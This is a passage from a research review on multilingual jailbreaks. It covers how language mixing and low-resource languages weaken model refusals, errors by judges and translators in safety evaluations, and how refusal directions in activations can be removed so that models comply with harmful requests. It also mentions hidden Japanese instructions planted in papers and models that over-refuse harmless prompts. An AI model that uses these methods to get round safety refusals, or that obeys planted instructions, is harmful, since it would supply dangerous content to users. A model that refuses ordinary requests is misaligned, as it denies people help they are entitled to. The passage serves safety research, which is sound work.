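*Minionese*, a benchmark covering 18 languages, compares mixing languages in a prompt with plain translation and with transliteration (writing a language in another script). Mixing still weakened refusals even with the lowest-resource languages, while the effect of transliteration depended on the script. Results like these are a good reason to include mixed-language prompts in safety tests, whether or not mixing has an effect of its own.

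### When a model doesn't refuse, does it help?

An attacker gains little when a model fails to refuse but can't answer competently. This matters most in low-resource languages, where models are weakest. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that models gave more harmful responses in these languages but also followed instructions less often.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the measured success rate of an attack can depend on the scoring method. The study tested three models on 50 harmful requests translated into low-resource languages and scored the same 150 cases in three ways. The success rate was 96.0% according to a check for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a fine-tuned classifier, and 2.7% according to a third scorer. Low-resource languages ranked as the most successful of eight kinds of attack on the first two measures and the least successful on the third.

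A review of 50 responses from Vicuna, an older open-weight model, explains much of the difference. In 31 of them, the model only translated the request back into English. This is the reverse of the Google Translate failure, because the model treated a request as text to translate. These responses contain no refusal, but they give the attacker nothing beyond the original question.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found a similar problem in Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 never refused a Yoruba prompt, although they refused many English ones. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Models that gave few harmful answers in Yoruba often did so because they had not understood the requests. If they understood Yoruba better but still did not refuse, they could give more harmful answers. Better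 comprehension does not have to lead to more harm, since Gemini 2.0 Flash understood prompts well and had low attack success rates in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

A model's weak writing in other languages can also make English look less safe by comparison. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* describes prompts that count as harmful because they ask for copyrighted song lyrics. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced English lyrics but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba. The comparison of 75 prompts includes only requests that the model can attempt in all six languages, so it leaves out requests like these.

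Mixed-language prompts may be more useful to an attacker than prompts in a language the model handles poorly. In tests by Yoo and colleagues, five of the six models gave relevant responses to mixed prompts more often than to Javanese ones. The models also tended to answer mixed prompts entirely in English, so they didn't have to write in a weaker language. But a refusal can count as relevant, and the relevance score doesn't measure whether an answer is accurate or usable.

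Poor comprehension doesn't fully explain the weaker refusals. Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini to identify both parts of each mixed-language request, and it succeeded for 70% of the prompts. Among requests it understood in both versions, Gemini still refused 5 to 6 percentage points less often when the harmful content was in Chinese or Spanish than when the request words were in those languages. Ceccatelli and colleagues also note that some models with strong scores for understanding speech were among the easiest to jailbreak.

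### Errors by judges and translators

The judges that label responses as refusals or compliance are also language models, and may be less accurate outside English. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers reviewed 320 of a judge's labels in each of five Indian languages. They agreed with the judge almost perfectly except in Telugu, where they rejected 68 labels. In all 68 cases, the judge had labelled a response a refusal but the reviewer considered it compliance, so the judge's errors made the models look safer than they were. Four prompts accounted for 46 of these errors.

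Judges recognise refusals more accurately than harm. When Zhou and colleagues had people check 185 responses, their two judges matched the human labels for refusal in 182 and 183 cases, and for harmful compliance in 178 and 177. In an earlier pilot, replacing one judge with another raised the share of Gemini's responses labelled harmful from 6.4% to 17.4%, although the responses were the same. The differences between prompt versions changed much less, so comparisons made by the same judge are more reliable than absolute rates.

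Translation errors affect the prompts. Native speakers working with Zhang and colleagues rated 945 human-written MultiJail translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. One translation turned hot-wiring a car into warming it. A model that explains how to warm a car has given a harmless answer, but a judge comparing that answer with the English prompt may misjudge it.

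Translation errors seem to distort individual prompts more than overall results, since translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gap. Even among 30 well-translated prompts with unusually large gaps, the native speakers found cultural or conceptual mismatches in 12, such as references to American institutions. Some prompts sounded less threatening in the other language.

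GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English MultiJail prompts as benign or mostly harmless. One of them asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, and a model should help with that. The mixed-language study used the same 315 prompts, so some of the responses counted as successful attacks in both studies may be good answers to reasonable questions.

Refusing too much can also hide a language problem. Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language, but it refused only 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other 11 languages. GPT-OSS-20B had almost no successful attacks in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), partly because it refused many harmless requests in every language tested. If we tested only harmful prompts, both models would seem to have no language problem, but Turkish or Bengali speakers with ordinary questions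 might find Qwen less helpful than English speakers would.

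## How do models represent several languages internally?

Studies of models' activations mostly support the idea that models convert languages such as Spanish and English into a common form and work on that, rather than processing each with separate internal machinery. Early layers process the words and script of the input, middle layers represent much of the meaning in a form that several languages share, and late layers choose words in the output language. Models also keep information about which language is in use alongside the shared meaning. Researchers disagree about how close the shared form is to English, partly because their methods measure different things.

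### Reading the middle layers as if they were output

After the last layer, a model uses the activation *h* for the latest token to score every token in its vocabulary. Each vocabulary token *t* has its own output vector *u*ₜ. The model multiplies *h* by that vector entry by entry, adds the products, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(uₜ · h) ÷ the sum of exp(uₛ · h) over every token s in the vocabulary

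The *logit lens* applies this final step to an activation from an earlier layer. It shows which word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the lens on Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. One prompt gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then asked for the Chinese for *fleur* ("flower"). The lens showed no sensible answer in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word "flower" became the most probable, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest Llama 2 model, which has 80 layers, English led from about layer 41 to layer 70.

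Wendler and colleagues suggested that the model's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because the model saw so much English in training. This could explain why the model seems to translate through English, even if it doesn't. They measured how much of each activation lies in directions that affect the choice of word. On a scale where output vectors average 100%, the activations stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%, so most of the activation held information that the logit lens can't display.

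Their prompts all had one-word answers. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the lens to whole sentences and reached a stronger conclusion. For each word a model wrote, they checked whether its English equivalent had appeared in the earlier layers. In Mandarin text, this was true of 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which Cohere trained on 23 languages. The effect was strongest for nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya, small grammatical words such as "the" rarely appeared in English first.

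### Swapping activations between prompts

The logit lens only reads a model's activations, so it can't show whether they affect the output. *Activation patching* tests this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another and checking how the output changes.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and the other to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

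| Layer of the copied activation | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| **0 to 11** | "lemon" in Chinese |
| **12 to 16** | "lemon" in Italian |
| **17 to 31** | "book" in Italian |

At layers 12 to 16, the copied activation changed the output language but not the word's meaning. The model had evidently determined the language before the concept, and the two could vary separately.

This result doesn't show whether the concept itself is the same in every language. Dumas and colleagues reasoned that if it is, a word's activation should be roughly the sum of a concept part and a language part. Averaging the activations for "book" over several languages would then keep the concept and blur only the language:

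average of (concept + language) = concept + average of the language parts

To test whether languages share a representation of a concept, researchers averaged a model's activations for the concept from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They then inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese translation prompt in place of the French word. The model became more likely to give the right Chinese word than when they inserted an activation from a single language. If each language represented the concept differently, averaging should have made it less clear. Averaging over different prompts in one language pair did not produce this improvement, so it came from combining languages. Several other models showed the same improvement. The test covered only simple, picturable concepts, not words such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit* (the feeling of being alone in the woods), which have no close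 equivalent in other languages.

Whole sentences show a similar order. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the last token's activation from the good run into the bad one. For comparison, they copied activations from good translations of unrelated sentences. These activations could supply a language but not the right content.

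In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, activations copied at layer 16 switched the output to English equally well whichever sentence they came from. At layer 17, activations from the same sentence began to work better than the others. On multiple-choice reading questions, activations from the same question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while those from other questions left it near the 25% expected from guessing. The model selected a particular language other than English only at layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same sequence in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

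They call the early signal a default to English. The switch is expected, because the good translations in that test were all into English. The eight-layer delay for other languages is better evidence of a default. Whether language or content comes first may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall in which the content came first.

### Splitting activations into features

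A single number in an activation, which researchers call a *neuron*, often responds to unrelated things. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To get cleaner units, researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild each activation from a few patterns in a large dictionary:

activation = constant + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

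Each *v* is a direction called a *feature*, and each *f* is that feature's strength. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one activation, so researchers can inspect the few features that are active. A feature that responds to plural nouns in many languages is a shared representation, and one that responds only to Chinese text is language-specific.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They trained probes to detect grammatical properties such as gender, number and tense in 23 languages, and identified the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each probe. For some properties, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

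They then tested the probes again after removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages, which cut the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, close to chance. Two languages is a low bar for calling a feature multilingual, but removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features cut accuracy almost as much, to 64%. Llama 3's training text was more than 90% English, so a model doesn't seem to need a balanced mix of languages to develop shared representations of grammar.

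Brinkmann and colleagues could turn a singular into a plural, or present tense into past, by changing a single feature shared across languages while the model translated. This usually left other grammatical properties intact. However, they often had to push a feature beyond its natural range, which sometimes produced nonsense, and some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

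### Anthropic's study of "small" in three languages

In March 2025, Anthropic published a study on its Transformer Circuits Thread that traced how features influence one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used the same prompt in English, French and Chinese to ask for the opposite of "small". In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt, using cues such as the opening quotation mark, and steered the model to "large", *grand* or the Chinese equivalent.

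The researchers tested this account by replacing one group of features at a time.

| Features | Shared between languages? | Result of replacing them |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding an opposite** | Yes | With features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in the prompt's language |
| **Smallness** | Yes | With features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| **Language of the prompt** | No | The model gave the same answer in another language |

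The replacement features for synonyms and heat came from English prompts but worked in French and Chinese too, although the synonym features took effect only at about four times their normal strength. Of 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagram for every prompt. The method can't show how the model directs its attention between tokens, an important step in this case.

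A broader test used paragraphs on many topics and their translations. In the middle layers, a paragraph and its translation tended to activate the same features, while features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language. According to Anthropic, larger models share more features between languages. Compared with a smaller model, sharing increased most for language pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

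*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used a similar method on other models and also found shared circuits. Changing a small set of language features in the final layers was enough to change the output language.

### Do models think in English?

Schut and colleagues argue that models make their main decisions in a form centred on English, while Dumas and colleagues argue that models represent concepts independently of language. Wendler and colleagues take a middle position, that the concepts are shared across languages but biased towards English. The Transformer Circuits Thread study supports a similar view. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for largeness connect more directly to English words, while other languages rely more on extra language-specific features. The researchers describe this as a multilingual representation with English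 as the default output.

Much of the evidence for English as an internal language comes from the logit lens, which measures only how close an activation is to particular output words. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares it with two other ways of reading the same activations. The *tuned lens* applies a correction, learned separately for each layer, before comparing the activation with output words. The other method ignores output words and estimates which language's typical activations a given activation most resembles.

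On non-English exam questions, the ordinary lens gave much more weight to English than the alternatives, which favoured the language of the question. The difference was largest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. But the alternatives are also biased. Researchers train the tuned lens to predict the final output, so it could hide real intermediate processing in English. An activation can also resemble other activations from Chinese text and still be closest to an English word.

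The role of English inside the model also varies between models. When Bayazit and colleagues tested translation between languages other than English, English competed strongly in the middle layers of Llama 2, less in Aya 23 and least in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), Qwen 3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than two models adapted to Japanese did.

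Schut and colleagues have one result that doesn't depend on the lens. They *steered* models by adding a direction to the activations to push the output towards a topic. Directions computed from different languages were fairly similar, but those from English text worked better than those from the language the model was writing in. English's advantage is hard to explain if the shared form favours no language. It doesn't require the model to translate into English, because a model may represent topics more cleanly in the language it handles best.

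If models use concepts that are shared across languages but connect most easily to English words, that would explain most of these findings. The English bias would then be a matter of degree, and would shrink as developers train models on more text in other languages.

Some models also use English in the text they write before answering. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), agents that use software tools often translated a task into English first. When the experimenters removed the translation tool, the agents acted less consistently across languages, especially those that had relied on it most.

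Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview switched between Chinese and English in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese maths problems, but in only 0.6% of its answers to English ones. Forcing it to reason only in Chinese lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on one set of problems, but raised it on questions from China's college entrance exam. The language of the written reasoning is weak evidence about the middle layers, because the late layers choose the words.

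### Removing the features of one language

In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied language-specific features to explain why models sometimes switch to the wrong language. They scored each feature for a language by taking its average strength on text in that language and subtracting its average on text in the others. A feature that averages 8 on Chinese text and 0.5 on other text would score 7.5 for Chinese. In earlier experiments they describe, removing a language's highest-scoring features clearly impaired the model in that language but barely affected it in others.

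They then collected responses in which Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models had switched to Chinese for no reason. The Chinese feature grew stronger over the tokens before the switch. Subtracting it just before the first Chinese token made the switch less common, while subtracting an English feature had little effect, so the Chinese feature helps cause the switch. The stray Russian letters that Oh and colleagues found in Korean answers may have a similar cause, but they did not examine activations.

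Deng and colleagues also used these features during fine-tuning, adding a penalty whenever the features of an unwanted language rose above the level they usually have in text in other languages. The table shows how often two of their models slipped into each language after fine-tuning on the larger of two datasets.

| Model and training | Into Chinese | Into Russian | Into Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
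| **Gemma 2 2B, ordinary** | 0.74% | 0.57% | 3.45% |
| **Gemma 2 2B, with penalty** | 0.42% | 0.22% | 0.73% |
| **Gemma 2 9B, ordinary** | 0.78% | 0.12% | 0.81% |
| **Gemma 2 9B, with penalty** | 0.41% | 0.01% | 0.13% |

The penalty cut unwanted switching by more than half in most tests and did little or no harm to scores on other benchmarks. Most starting rates were below 1%, so some of the large percentage reductions involve few responses.

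Features don't capture everything about language, however. Qian and Scherrer found that the early English signal in Gemma 3 behaves like a single direction, but no set of features reproduced its effect. Features in later layers distinguished closely related languages, but changing the last token's activation there did not change the output language, so a feature that identifies a language may not control it at that point.

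### What happens inside a model when the input is mixed

Most of this research uses text in one language at a time, apart from translation prompts. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, examined mixed sentences directly. They gave ten models factual questions in four versions: English, another language, an English sentence with foreign words, and a foreign sentence with English words. For each mixed question, they measured whether its activations were closer to the English version or to the other one:

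anchor bias = similarity to the English version − similarity to the other version

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two averaged activations, adjusted for how similar the activations for unrelated questions are in the same layer. A positive anchor bias means the mixed question is closer to English.

| Version of the question | Average anchor bias | Average answer score (out of 100) |
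|---|---|---|
| **English** | – | 14.8 |
| **English sentence, foreign words** | +0.246 | 11.3 |
| **Foreign sentence, English words** | −0.320 | 8.7 |
| **Other language** | – | 6.7 |

The activations tended to follow the language that supplied the grammar. The difference was small in the early layers and largest in the last 30% of layers. It also appeared when Spanish replaced English as the reference language, so it isn't specific to English.

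The language of the words also has an influence, alongside grammar. English made up 59% of the tokens in the English sentences but only 40% in the foreign ones. The effect persisted in questions with a more even balance. But in another test, which changed only the word order, the language of the words determined which version the activations were closer to, and the grammar affected only how much closer they were.

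As in Mohamed and colleagues' results, scores on mixed questions fell on average between those on the two unmixed versions. But three Qwen models did slightly worse on foreign-language questions containing English words than on questions entirely in the foreign language. Qwen3.5 27B, for example, scored 10.4 with the English words and 11.8 without them. Mixing may therefore itself lower scores somewhat in models that know both languages well.

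Park and colleagues tested whether the position of the activations matters by moving those of the foreign words towards those of the English words in the same question, only in the last 30% of layers. Average scores rose in all 13 models, mostly by about a point or less, and the rise was statistically significant in 11. Moving the activations in a random direction usually helped less. One model also gained when it had to answer in Korean or Spanish, so the gains did not come only from matching the answer's language.

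Oh and colleagues found that some models answered in Korean when an English sentence contained Korean nouns. If those models resemble the ones Park and colleagues tested, their activations would have been closer to those for the English version of the question even when they answered in Korean. In that case, the language that a mixed sentence most resembles internally would not determine the language of the answer. No one appears to have measured both the activations and the answer language in the same model.

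Changing the language can also move activations across a whole prompt. In *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs*, Yoo, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models five example questions that changed from another language into English, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% English. They also told the models to translate new questions in the same gradual way before answering.

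The table gives Qwen3 32B's accuracy on a general knowledge test. The examples were in French, Korean and Yoruba, and none were in the low-resource languages, Swahili and Telugu.

| Method | Questions in the example languages | Questions in other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples in English** | 70.8% | 41.2% |
| **Instruction to translate into English** | 74.5% | 42.0% |
| **Gradual change into English** | 76.8% | 46.0% |
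| **Gradual change out of English** | 75.0% | 45.2% |

Moving towards English helped more than moving away from it, but most of the gain appeared in both directions. In plots of the activations, Korean questions moved closer to their English equivalents when the gradual examples came first. Yoo and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to this shift, but the plots can't establish that, because English text earlier in the prompt could shift the activations without improving the answer. The model also translated the question before answering, which may have helped too.

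### What the picture predicts

If a model's middle layers use shared features for different languages, the model should be able to understand an instruction in any language it has learned well, even when the surrounding text is in another language. This fits the peer review experiment, in which hidden Japanese instructions worked inside English papers. The prediction is weaker for languages the model has learned poorly, because text in those languages may not reliably activate the shared features.

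A model may respond differently to the same instruction in two languages even if it understands both versions. Its activations still contain information about the language of the prompt and of the expected answer, and later layers can use that information. Training could therefore link a behaviour to an instruction's meaning, its language or both. This could explain why GPT-OSS-20B processed Arabic and Thai but largely ignored instructions in those languages.

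None of these experiments measured whether a model treats a sentence as a command or as text to process, or whether it refuses a harmful request. These behaviours could depend on shared representations, language-specific ones, or how the two combine.

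## Do models use one refusal mechanism for all languages?

Models use much of the same refusal mechanism across languages, but not all of it. In languages where a model usually refuses harmful requests, its refusals depend on nearly the same direction in its activations. In languages in which it performs poorly, harmful requests often produce a weaker signal along that direction. The later steps that turn the signal into a refusal may also differ between languages.

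### Finding a refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction in a model's activations can control whether it refuses English requests. To find such a direction, researchers record a model's activations for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, always at the same layer and token position. They average each set and subtract:

r = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

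This is the *difference in means*. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so *r* = (3, 4). Dividing *r* by its length, 5, gives a direction of length 1, *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful requests score 6.4 and 9.2 along this direction, and the harmless ones score 3.0 and 2.6.

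Averaging cancels out much of what varies within each set, such as the topic. But any other consistent difference between the sets also ends up in *r*. If the harmful requests were longer, for example, *r* would partly reflect length. Researchers therefore test the direction by removing it from an activation *h* or adding it:

removing: h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

adding: h′ = h + αr, where α sets the strength

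With α = 1, adding *r* to the harmless vector (1, 3) gives (4, 7), which raises the score from 3 to 8. If the direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model answer harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers remove the direction at every layer and token, but they only need to add it at one layer.

Each combination of layer and token position gives a different candidate for *r*. Researchers choose the candidate whose removal most reduces the model's tendency to start its reply with a refusal word such as "Sorry".

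### Removing one language's direction from the others

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, applied this method to 14 languages. They translated English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate, and computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then tested models on another 572 harmful prompts per language. They translated the answers into English where necessary, and a classifier judged whether each one complied.

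The table gives compliance rates for some of the languages before any change to the activations.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| **German** | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| **Chinese** | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| **Thai** | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| **Korean** | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| **Yoruba** | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Across four model families, removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in every language where the model had usually refused. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma already complied with 57% of requests, the rate rose to 87%.

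When Wang and colleagues removed a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai instead of English, compliance in the other languages still approached or exceeded 90% in all three models. Adding a direction lowered compliance. The English one reduced Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba.

Removing the English direction also disrupted German refusals. This is strong evidence that refusals in different languages share a necessary step, though other steps could still differ.

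The choice of prompts may also make the directions look more alike. Before computing each direction, the researchers dropped harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse. The directions are therefore based on harmful requests that the model tends to refuse in each language, which may not be typical of harmful requests in that language.

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a similar overlap in a model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The most effective English and Chinese directions came from nearby layers and token positions.

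### Why do models refuse less if the direction is the same?

Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages were roughly parallel. This is compatible with Llama's 83% compliance rate in Yoruba, because harmful requests in two languages can move activations different distances along the same direction.

In the two-number example, the average harmful request scores 7.8 and the average harmless one 2.8. Suppose that in a second language the averages are (3.2, 3.6) and (2, 2). The difference is (1.2, 1.6), which is parallel to (3, 4) but only 40% as long, and the average harmful request scores 4.8. If the model refuses requests that score above 5, it will refuse the average harmful request in the first language but answer the one in the second. Removing the direction would still disable refusals in both languages.

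To measure how well models separate harmful from harmless requests, the researchers used the *silhouette score*. For each activation, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its own set, and *b* its average distance from those in the other set:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

An activation with *a* = 4 and *b* = 8 scores 0.5. If *a* rises to 6, the score falls to 0.25. An average near 1 means the two clusters are compact and well separated, and an average near 0 means they overlap.

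| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 0.496 | 0.389 | 0.306 |
| **German** | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.288 |
| **Chinese** | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.283 |
| **Thai** | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.276 |
| **Yoruba** | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.230 |

English had the highest score in all three models. Wang and colleagues conclude that weak separation in other languages leaves models open to jailbreaks. In their plots, the harmful requests that models answered lay between the refused requests and the harmless ones. Moving refused requests towards the answered ones made models answer 20% to 70% of them, and the reverse change restored nearly all refusals.

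However, the silhouette scores don't predict which of the other languages is riskiest. Yoruba scored second highest in Llama and Qwen, although both models complied with harmful requests far more often in Yoruba than in any other language. German scored lowest in Llama, which refused nearly all the harmful requests in German. The researchers explain the Yoruba result by suggesting that the harmful requests form a compact cluster but aren't well separated from the harmless ones.

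In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) give a better explanation of the low-resource failures, which is that the models represent harmfulness but don't act on it. They tested the same three models in 23 languages and found that average refusal rates for harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. They then computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and compared how harmful and harmless prompts in the same language scored along it. In most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused, the harmful prompt scored higher more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

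In low-resource languages, harmful prompts usually still scored higher than harmless ones, but they scored lower than harmful prompts in high-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues also had to add more of the direction to maximize Qwen's refusals in low-resource languages. These results resemble the example's second language, where harmful requests score higher than harmless ones but not high enough to trigger refusal.

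Low silhouette scores are compatible with this finding. The silhouette score uses distances in every dimension, so differences unrelated to harm, such as topic, can make clusters overlap even when harmful and harmless requests are easy to tell apart along the refusal direction.

### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the 2025 study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

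These high rates create a ceiling effect. Removing the English direction raised compliance by 95 points in English but only 7 in Tajik, where it could have risen by at most 8. Ivanova therefore divides the rise by the largest rise possible:

corrected effect = (compliance after − compliance before) ÷ (100% − compliance before)

For the English direction and Tajik requests, this gives (99.1 − 92.0) ÷ (100 − 92.0) = 7.1 ÷ 8.0, or about 0.89, so removing the English direction was nearly as effective in Tajik as in English. The table shows compliance after each removal, with the corrected effect in brackets.

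| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| **English** | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| **Belarusian** | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| **Bashkir** | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| **Tajik** | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

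Removing the Tajik direction did not change the compliance rate in Tajik, which was 92.0% both before and after. Without the correction, the high rate after removal might make the direction seem to work. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir by 15.7 points. The corrected effect is below −1 because this fall is larger than the 12.1 points by which compliance could have risen.

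Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably control refusals in any of the languages, though the results are slightly more mixed. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. The Bashkir direction also had some effect in Belarusian, though almost none in English.

The correction is also unreliable when compliance has little room to rise. In Tajik, the remaining 8 points are about 46 of the 572 requests, so a change in five answers moves the corrected effect by about 0.11. The Belarusian direction's effect of 0.13 on Bashkir could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for compliance after removing that direction is 86.9% to 92.1%, which includes the original 87.9%.

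Refusal directions therefore transfer between languages to varying degrees. The English and Belarusian directions affected refusals in most of the languages, and the Tajik direction affected them in some. The Bashkir direction had little effect outside Belarusian except to lower compliance. Adding the English direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

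A weak direction may partly reflect a lack of usable examples. If a model seldom refuses in Bashkir, there are few refusals whose activations can be averaged, so the average will be noisy. Layer 30, where Ivanova measured the directions, may also be the wrong layer. The Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one there, but the two were most alike around layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction was most like the English one around layers 20 to 25. All these results come from one model, and no native speaker checked the translations.

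Another study found almost no overlap with English in low-resource languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts reappears in the other language:

retained share = (r for English · r for the other language) ÷ (r for English · r for English)

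In the example with (3, 4) and (1.2, 1.6), this is 10 ÷ 25, or 40%. In the real models, it was below 10% for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. For Amharic in Llama it was −7%, so harmful Amharic prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones.

This conflicts with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Amharic in a Llama model and found that harmful prompts usually scored higher. The studies used different prompts and computed their directions from different languages. Oppong and colleagues took their main figures from layer 16 in every model, while Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing the direction had the most effect.

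Oppong and colleagues also measured only activations, not behaviour, so low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the English direction has no influence. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that directions computed from English restored refusals in Hausa, Igala, Igbo and Yoruba, although the method failed when the model's original refusal rate was very low or high.

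### From recognising harm to writing a refusal

Researchers usually compute a "refusal direction" by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so the direction may mainly represent harm. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, separated harm from refusal in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major languages of India. They computed one direction from harmful and harmless requests, and another from answers in which the model refused or complied.

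The harm direction was very similar across languages in the middle of the model. At layer 11 of 19, the cosine between the English direction and those of five Indian languages was about 0.90, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But the harm direction was nearly unrelated to the refusal direction at every layer, with cosines between -0.10 and 0.10. The changes that accompanied a refusal were largest in the late layers.

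The harm direction still influenced refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at every step as the model wrote its answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding it in a single pass had no lasting effect, because the change faded within about two layers.

Sarvam-30B is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Most of its layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use was most closely related to harm. English shared five to seven of its ten experts with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at the last layer. The overlap fell in the same way in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model.

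Refusals in one language could fail in the model's later layers even when the earlier harm signal is shared across languages. Kompella and Mahajan call this a candidate mechanism. It remains unproven because the list of experts shows which are active around harmful requests, but not which cause refusals.

Aziz and colleagues found evidence of a similar break in models that don't use a mixture of experts. They used a classifier to detect harmful prompts in low-resource languages and added the harm direction to the model's activations for the prompts it flagged. Of the harmful prompts that Qwen still answered, 68% had received this intervention, compared with 6% for Gemma. Qwen often seems to need more than a stronger harm signal to refuse.

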